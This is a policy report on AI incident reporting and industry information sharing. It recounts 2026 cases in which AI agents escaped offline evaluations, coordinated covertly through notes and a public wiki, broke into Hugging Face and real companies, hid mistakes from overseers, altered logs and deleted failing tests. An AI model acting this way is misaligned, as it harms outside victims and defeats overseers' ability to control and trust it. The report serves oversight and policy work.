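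Pooling incident reports in a central public body can be safer than exchanging them directly, even though one break-in could expose everybody's data, because direct exchange creates more copies. Suppose six AI developers have ten incident reports each. If they exchange all their reports through connectors, each developer ends up with the full set of 60. If each has a 2% chance of a serious break-in every year, there is an 11% chance that at least one full set leaks in a given year. If they instead send the reports to a public body that releases only summaries, only that body holds the full set. Its yearly chance of a serious break-in would have to be more than five times a developer's before the central option became the riskier one.

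A public body that held reports of every developer's failures would attract foreign intelligence services, and public bodies often struggle to hire good security staff. Developers would also lose the ability to withhold a report from one recipient. The health system limits these risks by collecting data only after somebody has a permit to study it. An AI scheme could likewise collect detailed logs only after granting a permit, and routinely send the central body just a short description of each incident.

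A secure environment limits access to a few named people, who need not work for a competitor, though like usage control it can't make them forget what they have seen. Companies have to trust the access body more than they would have to trust a catalogue operator. To make that easier, the health regulation requires the body to avoid conflicts of interest and to publish its permits and refusals within 30 working days, with reasons for the refusals.

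### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Airlines fly similar aircraft. If the altimeter display on an Airbus A320 confuses one crew, every airline with that model has a reason to learn about it. AI models differ more, so aviation is a better comparison for things developers have in common, such as widely used software tools or the web pages their agents read.

Airlines also rarely compete on safety, or at least rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals. One reason may be that there are so few deaths to compare. The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights* (2026) reports that commercial air transport accounted for only four of the 116. But passengers may start to choose airlines by their safety records. Euronews' *Which European airlines rank highest in new 10-year safety index?* (2026) put Aegean, Ryanair and Austrian at the top.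 If such rankings ever drew on occurrence reports, an airline could improve its position by reporting less. That is probably why the preamble to the 2014 regulation opposes using the exchanged information as a benchmark of safety performance. Similarly, EASA did not intend a study of airline crews and control-centre staff, which used data from the repository, to evaluate individual operators.

The harder problem is that an AI incident report can reveal how a company trains its models. A report of a wrongly set altimeter reveals nothing about an airline's ticket prices or planned routes. But suppose an AI model has learned to delete the tests its code fails rather than fix the code. To help other developers avoid this, the report would have to describe the tasks and rewards that taught the model to cheat, which are part of the company's training method. The company could leave them out, but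 then the report would describe only a symptom that rivals may already have seen.

In a secure environment, independent researchers could study the training records of several developers and publish only the general cause. Sometimes, though, the general cause would itself be the trade secret, and the access body would have to choose between warning the industry and protecting one company's method. That would be much harder than deciding whether to merge two age groups in a table.

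The rule of three would also work less well for AI developers than for airlines. It suits events that happen often at many companies, such as bad approaches. With six developers, a statistic about a rare failure might come from only one or two of them and would then have to stay hidden. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a single developer's models, so other developers could not have learned its lessons from a statistic and needed an account of what happened.

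AI developers would probably find it easiest to pool reports of outside attacks, the nearest equivalent in AI to jammed satellite signals. If criminals hide instructions in web pages to take over AI agents, a developer can report the pages without admitting a mistake or explaining how it trained its model. It might still prefer not to say whether the attack worked.

A voluntary programme like Data4Safety would be a more comfortable start for AI developers than a legal duty. But its airlines had faced compulsory reporting for years before they joined, so the authorities already knew about many of their mistakes. The programme also developed without much urgency. EASA began with a feasibility study in 2015, and the platform that members now use went live in June 2024.

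## The AI incidents of 2026 and the rules on reporting them

AI developers had much less practice than airlines at reporting their mistakes when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU and California had only recently introduced duties to report AI incidents, and New York's had not yet taken effect.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many training tasks ran in isolated environments, where each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) was supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in an internal software service, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and by 26 May some had used the same service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road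 ahead* (2026), an internal team saw both the notes and the internet access in late May.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, but responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the software service and took it down. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the service and told its maker about the flaw. When evaluations resumed on 7 July, the leaders of the response still did not know that the agents had been using the service as a message board.

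The agents were back online within a day or two. Their evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a new message board. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. OpenAI lists 41 servers where they ran code and four private code repositories they downloaded. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

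### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by AI agents and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model had carried out the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to start its own investigation. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies connected these findings, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had been involved.

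*OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) says that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until Hugging Face, the victim, told it several weeks later. In its dated account, OpenAI puts the gap at about a week and says its own alert started the inquiry. By either account, Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI, whose models were responsible.

The announcement left out many details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing for more, but OpenAI gave no date for a full account. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, had asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. OpenAI added some facts on 28 July, including that the agents had used four accounts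 on four other services. It published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own findings on the models' behaviour the same day.

### The wiki incident

Another incident from the same spring stayed private for longer. On 24 May, OpenAI agents began writing to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They left roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". They used the site to share answers to timed research tasks and to discuss ways out of their isolated environments.

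A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them. On 21 June someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site, and the editing stopped the next day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The researchers published the pages on 4 September, 75 days after the visit from OpenAI's network, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later.

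OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question and written about it in research publications. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, had gone through its process for security incidents. The explanation is plausible, since the agents on the wiki did not break into anyone's production systems. But the category OpenAI chose also determined whether anyone outside the company would hear about the episode promptly.

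### What Anthropic found when it looked

Though short, OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

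In all three, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A third broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

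Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, it found evaluation runs that its first search had missed, and a fourth incident, from January. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that it had then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

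| Incident | Began | Developer made the connection | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July, after warning signs from May | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Wiki posts | 24 May | Apparently by 21 June | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September, by Anthropic |

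This is unusually direct evidence that one developer's report can be valuable to another. Anthropic had held the records of its April incident for about three months without noticing the incident, then took a day to find it once there was a reason to look. Anthropic says it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. A routine review might have found the same incidents later, but the victims did not know that they needed to do anything.

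The useful part of the announcement was very general. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had an open internet connection. If OpenAI had shared a failure pattern of the kind that carmakers exchange through Catena-X, and had defined it narrowly around its own flaw, a search for that pattern would have found nothing at Anthropic. Asking whether any model had reached the internet from a test that should have been offline did work. That question revealed no trade secrets, and OpenAI could publish it in a blog post.

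A detailed report lets developers build tests that recreate parts of an incident, which they can't do from a one-line warning. Anthropic later built such tests from its own incidents and from those other companies had disclosed, including one test inspired by the Hugging Face attack. In its replica of a broken hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

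*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers quickly identified incidents similar to Anthropic's at other firms, but Anthropic's experience alone doesn't show how many firms would have found something if they had looked equally hard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used to take unauthorised actions.

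Early reports can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with its models, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that excused what they were doing. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and attributed that reliance to its wish to disclose quickly. A rival that acted only on the July version might have checked its internet connections without changing how it trained its models.

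### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework together with six incident reports. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers which cases the company will report, how it decides to disclose them and what each report will contain. All six cases came from the previous six months and involved systems still in development. Agents had made up data, hidden mistakes from the people overseeing them and moved files onto the public internet without permission. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI would start publishing such reports regularly.

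The framework covers cases like the wiki incident, because a case no longer has to look like a security breach before OpenAI considers publishing it. Fried and Sabin also reported that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. That process may matter more than the public reports, since the warning signs seen in one part of OpenAI in May did not reach another.

Anthropic has also promised to publish more often, with criteria for what it will report and when. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October and describes four kinds of less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved American government sites. Anthropic told the agencies and the White House but withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing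 weaknesses in their systems.

Each company follows its own criteria, so a reader can't use the two sets of reports to compare how often their models misbehave.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. California has SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, follows a similar approach.

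| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | Largely the same as California's |
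| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office |

If the Hugging Face break-in had met the reporting triggers in all three jurisdictions, and if New York's law had been in force, OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to tell New York, 25 July to tell the EU and 4 August to tell California. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, before any of these dates, so the definitions of an incident mattered more than the deadlines.

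California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The wording of the state's law, SB 53, probably explains why. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if this causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A developer has to report harm only when a "catastrophic risk" materialises, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

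The rule on deception comes closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter their logs to hide their cheating. ExploitGym tests hacking, so it was arguably not designed to provoke deception of OpenAI. But officials could reasonably answer that cheating in an evaluation did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

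OpenAI did notify the EU. The European rules don't depend on physical injury, and the code, which OpenAI has signed, expressly lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that companies should report. The wiki posts would be harder to fit into either set of rules, because they caused a moderator a lot of work but hardly serious harm to property.

In both the EU and California, incident reports go to officials, who keep them largely confidential. The AI Act obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. California's emergency office will publish an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. That could help developers see which kinds of failure are becoming common, but a summary published months after an incident would not have prompted Anthropic to check its records on 23 July. GovAI points out that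 the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, nor does it require an outside investigation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By that measure, 2026 was discouraging. GovAI observes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

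### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI recommends seven changes:

- Make developers report near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to attribute an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Test safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.
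- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Several of these would have made a difference in 2026. All the incidents in the table happened during training or evaluation, before the public could use the models involved. With better attribution, Hugging Face would have known whose agents were in its systems. Anthropic could find an incident from January only because it still had the records in August. If a rule required companies to preserve data, finding such incidents would not depend on each company's habits.

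A broad reporting duty could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. In Anthropic's search, software flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million records for possible signs of internet access, and a closer review by Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If a company had to report every flagged record and an official spent one minute on each, the job would take about 77 working years. GovAI isn't proposing this, but a law that used the term "near miss" without defining it would leave cautious lawyers to decide how much to report. A narrower trigger, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, would have covered Anthropic's four incidents and the Hugging Face break-in while creating very little work for officials.

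Companies could also object that mandatory reporting would make them less open. A developer that expects a regulator to use its report may write as little as the law allows, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published long and sometimes embarrassing accounts that no law required. Similarly, Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting. They suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest, but they don't conclude that the state should require less.

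Anthropic's July report is the best evidence for relying on companies to report voluntarily, because the victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks and the company could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI's record is weaker evidence, because it announced its role in the Hugging Face incident after the victim had gone public, and acknowledged the wiki posts after outsiders had published them. If reporting became compulsory, a safe harbour might preserve some of this candour. European aviation law similarly protects staff who report their own mistakes. How much a safe harbour would help depends on whether it also covers lawsuits from victims, which a regulator often can't prevent.

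Three proposals in Congress in December 2026 would affect reporting mostly indirectly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a federal regulator to oversee the evaluation of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, so companies would still have to report to California and New York. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see unreported failures. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which could discourage companies from describing such actions in writing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

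### What a data space would have changed

Once Anthropic knew about its incidents, a data space might have helped to warn other developers. The same outside company, Irregular, had built all four of the faulty test environments. If Irregular used a similar set-up for other developers, it could have sent each of them an alert like those that Catena-X suppliers send about faulty parts, without naming Anthropic. A data space could not have helped before 23 July, because Anthropic did not yet know about the incidents, and it would not have delivered OpenAI's warning any faster than a public blog post did.

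In the Hugging Face incident, the early failures were within OpenAI. One team saw the message board in May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know about it. OpenAI needed a link between these two groups of its own staff, whereas connectors link companies. It also needed better detection, because its software for finding signs of misbehaviour in models' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

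A data space would have been more likely to help in the days after 16 July. Hugging Face was looking for an unknown attacker, and at some point its investigators found the name of an OpenAI server. If they had already had the name on 16 July and had sent it to every AI developer in a data space, OpenAI's software could have recognised it at once. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but three days before the agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster.

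Server names and stolen credentials can be matched automatically and reveal little about how anyone trains a model, so they suit a data space as well as the serial numbers of faulty brake sensors do. But Hugging Face had the evidence, so it would have had to be a member, and a data space limited to six frontier developers would have excluded it.

Membership might have solved another problem. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from the attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. OpenAI later gave it access through its programme for trusted defenders. With a verifiable credential identifying it as a defender, Hugging Face could have had such access before the attack, provided that the developers had agreed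 to accept the credential.

Between the announcement on 21 July and the technical report on 26 August, OpenAI could have used a data space to share confidential details that were too dangerous or too uncertain to publish. Other developers could then have checked for the same weakness weeks earlier. The electronic contracts would also have recorded who had received each version, so that OpenAI could send corrections to the right people. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September suggests that some corrections would have been needed. But OpenAI would have had to offer the details at a time when it was refusing to answer journalists' questions and its lawyers were involved in the investigation.

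The wiki case is the clearest example of that limitation. OpenAI seems to have known about the posts by 21 June, nearly three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If it had warned other developers then that agents were using outside websites to coordinate, they would have had something specific to search for. But OpenAI did not consider the posts an incident, so it would have had no reason to put them in an incident catalogue. A membership rule covering any unauthorised writing to an outside website might have changed that, if the researchers who knew about the posts had also known about the rule. Otherwise, data space members would have found out on 4 September, like everyone else, from people who had pieced the story together from the wiki's edit history.

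## What AI developers share through the Frontier Model Forum, and the standards body they plan

OpenAI and Anthropic already had a private channel for warning each other when the incidents of 2026 began. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit launched in 2023. In March 2025 its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The agreement is the closest equivalent frontier developers have to Catena-X or Data4Safety, though the Forum has published much less about how it works.

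### What members may share

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can share three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
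- Threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including details of the suspected attackers.
- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Most red-team findings would count as vulnerabilities and a worrying evaluation result as a capability of concern, but incident reports have no category of their own. If OpenAI had wanted to tell the other members in May that its agents were leaving each other notes and reaching the internet, it could have called this a flaw in the models or a sign of autonomy, or decided that the agreement did not cover it.

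The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the scope of its information sharing narrow. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams working on each risk, and that vague mandates tend to overwhelm people with information they can't use.

### The nine permitted uses

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information:

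| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems for spotting attackers, and build profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Change its safety training, for example by generating data to close a known gap |
| Incident response | Plan for particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and red-team exercises |
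| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Advance research and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Get better at noticing strange behaviour, break-ins or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The Forum's list is more precise than the label "safeguard improvement" in the earlier example usage policy. It clearly allows safety training, but it allows vulnerability assessments only of a company's own systems. A recipient could still try to argue that testing a rival's model was safety research.

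Catena-X also has a standard list of purposes, but a supplier attaches a policy to each dataset and can allow a file to be used only for one investigation. The Forum describes a single list for everything that members share. A member might be willing to let rivals train against its jailbreaks but not copy them into test collections that hundreds of employees can open. If the member can't permit one use without the other under the agreement, it has to accept both or keep the jailbreaks to itself.

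A Catena-X policy is also machine-readable, whereas people have to apply the Forum's list. The practical advantage is limited, because a connector can't detect why someone uses a file either. The surrounding terms may differ more. Catena-X publishes its default rules on affiliated companies, disputes and what happens when a contract ends. The Forum's public documents describe the agreement but don't state whether a recipient must ever delete anything, or whether Google DeepMind may share a finding with the rest of Alphabet.

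A list of permitted uses also cannot stop a company from learning about its competitors. If a member warns the others that its unreleased model can break into a well-defended network without help, they may use the warning to prepare their safeguards. But their managers will also know how far ahead the rival is, and will probably plan their next models accordingly.

### What the Forum has reported, and what it hasn't

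The Forum tried out information sharing before its members signed the agreement. It briefed researchers at other firms on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about people misusing its models. The two companies gave up little by sharing this material, since both were making it public.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that in the first year under the agreement, members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

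That is encouraging, because companies gave their direct competitors collections of working jailbreaks, which are both embarrassing and dangerous. It is also some evidence against the impression *FLARE-AI* gives that developers rarely pass on flaws that might affect their rivals.

The Forum has not said how many items its members exchanged, how long they waited before sharing them, how quickly recipients fixed anything or how often a member refused a request. Its standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed only three public updates by June 2026. If the members exchanged 60 items in the first year, that could mean ten from each of six companies, or 30 from each of two and none from the other four, which would be the free riding predicted in the six-developer example. The Forum could publish the total and the number of members that contributed without revealing any jailbreaks.

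The Forum also publishes little about compliance. It says its "legal and technical infrastructure" keeps exchanges secure and confidential, protects intellectual property, and ensures that members comply with antitrust law. It doesn't explain how it would detect a recipient using a finding to plan a product, what the penalty would be, or whether anyone audits recipients. It also doesn't say whether a member that contributes nothing still receives everything.

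Catena-X is not much better at detecting misuse, since it relies on participants to report one another. But outsiders can read its rules and look up who holds a valid certificate. Six companies whose researchers know each other may not need such formal arrangements, because a firm that abused a rival's trust would soon stop receiving information from it, though only if the rival found out.

### Attacks by outsiders and failures at home

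Forum members have a common interest in stopping adversarial distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another one on its outputs. The copier might open thousands of accounts, ask the model millions of questions and train on the answers. Distillation has many legitimate uses, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation becomes a security risk when outsiders do it on an industrial scale against a provider's terms (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards.

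A developer that detects such a campaign could tell the others which accounts, payment details or patterns of questions to look for. The Forum's agreement may well cover this as a threat, but none of the Forum's three updates mentions distillation, and Meserole did not say in his testimony how much members have told each other about it. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests the members' lawyers still had doubts.

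The six-developer example helps explain why companies might share more readily about attackers than about their own mistakes. A firm that discloses a failure loses 3 units, and each other firm gains 1, so a firm that shares has a net gain only if at least four others also share. Being attacked is less embarrassing, so a firm might lose only half a unit by reporting an attacker. Two firms that swap such reports would then each have a net gain of half a unit, and other firms could join them. A firm could still do slightly better by taking reports and giving none.

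With distillation, developers may not be tempted to receive warnings without sending any. If Anthropic blocks a copier, the copier can turn to OpenAI's models, so Anthropic benefits when OpenAI blocks the same accounts. This gives Anthropic a reason to send the warning even if it gets nothing back.

Some events in 2026 fit this account. Three rivals published warnings about distillation attacks on their models within two weeks, Google and OpenAI on 12 February and Anthropic on 23 February. OpenAI addressed its warning to a congressional committee on competition with China, so these documents were partly political, and they don't show that the companies exchanged any data. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a technical report 36 days after its first announcement.

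The break-in is also the best available test of whether members use the Forum to tell each other about their own failures. Some people at OpenAI knew in late May that agents had reached the internet, and the company seems to have known about the wiki posts by 21 June. Anthropic, a fellow member, says it began checking its records because of OpenAI's public disclosure in July. Either nobody sent a warning through the Forum before then, or the warning was too vague to prompt Anthropic to check. The most likely explanation may simply be that the OpenAI staff who deal with the Forum didn't know about the message board, since the company's incident responders didn't know about it either.

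Companies that do report their failures can also get into trouble for it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the White House's AI task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. In a message that week, the task force told AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The message could make companies report sooner, but it could also make their lawyers more nervous about putting anything in writing.

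The Forum is worried about the same effect. In its May brief, it argues that near misses generally suit voluntary channels better than legal reporting duties, and that companies will share less if telling the Forum about an event obliges them to tell a regulator too. It told a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. GovAI, by contrast, wants the law to cover near misses. The Forum is probably right that a lawyer would hesitate to approve a message that started a 72-hour deadline in New York. But the events of May and June were near misses, a voluntary channel was available, and there is no public sign that anyone used it. Lawmakers could require reports of near misses and still protect the Forum's members by starting the deadline when a company discovers an event, not when it tells other companies.

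### A Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

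The companies had first wanted a body under federal supervision. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

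The authority would set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, support outside testing before release, and spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already does some of this, but some planners doubt it has the resources.

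A common standard for what incident reports must contain would let readers compare OpenAI's reports with Anthropic's, but it wouldn't determine who receives them. The published plans leave open whether members would read one another's reports or only the authority's staff would.

The model for the authority is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel people from the industry. It can do this because the law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. As reported in September, the AI authority would have neither support, and its founders had not said what enforcement powers it would have. An AI developer could leave the authority and go on selling its models. Without some legal backing, the authority would be more like Catena-X than FINRA,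 but it would lack the powerful customers that made Catena-X hard to refuse.

The planned standards authority may yet get some official standing. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. As of early December there was no sign that the authority had launched.

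Membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models would reportedly stay out of the first round of evaluations, although the rules could apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold set by the authority itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the dispute was about who writes the guardrails, and that he did not object to having them.

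Cohere competes with the three founders, so Gomez has his own reasons to complain, but the worry is reasonable. A founder could favour a test that its own models pass easily, or a reporting procedure that only a company with a large compliance department can manage. An open membership process and some directors from outside the industry would help. The planners had considered well-known outsiders for the top jobs, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and Beth Barnes of the research group METR as a scientific adviser. They had not yet approached everyone on the list.

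Other critics doubt the authority would be strict enough. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

### External auditors by 31 December

Six companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in late September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company promised to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December.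 The companies are also to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Among other things, these controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face.

The accord, the Forum and the planned authority overlap without matching:

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House accord |
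|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as founders | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Main task | Exchange of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Internal controls, external auditors and board reviews |
| Status in early December 2026 | Running since March 2025 | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Signed in September, first deadline on 31 December |

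An external auditor could help with the problem of hidden reports by examining a developer's internal logs, if the company hires it to do that. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. None of the published commitments involves telling other developers what an auditor finds. The companies will also choose their auditors before the new authority exists to certify any, so in the first year an "external auditor" could be a specialist with full access, an accountancy firm that reads the safety policies, or anything in between.

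### The case for an AI sharing centre

The American banking, hospital and power industries each have an information sharing and analysis centre, a membership organisation whose staff collect warnings of cyberattacks, study them and send out advice. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 research agenda that proposes something similar for AI, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other organisations to rank possible measures. They ranked information and incident sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness and second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI.

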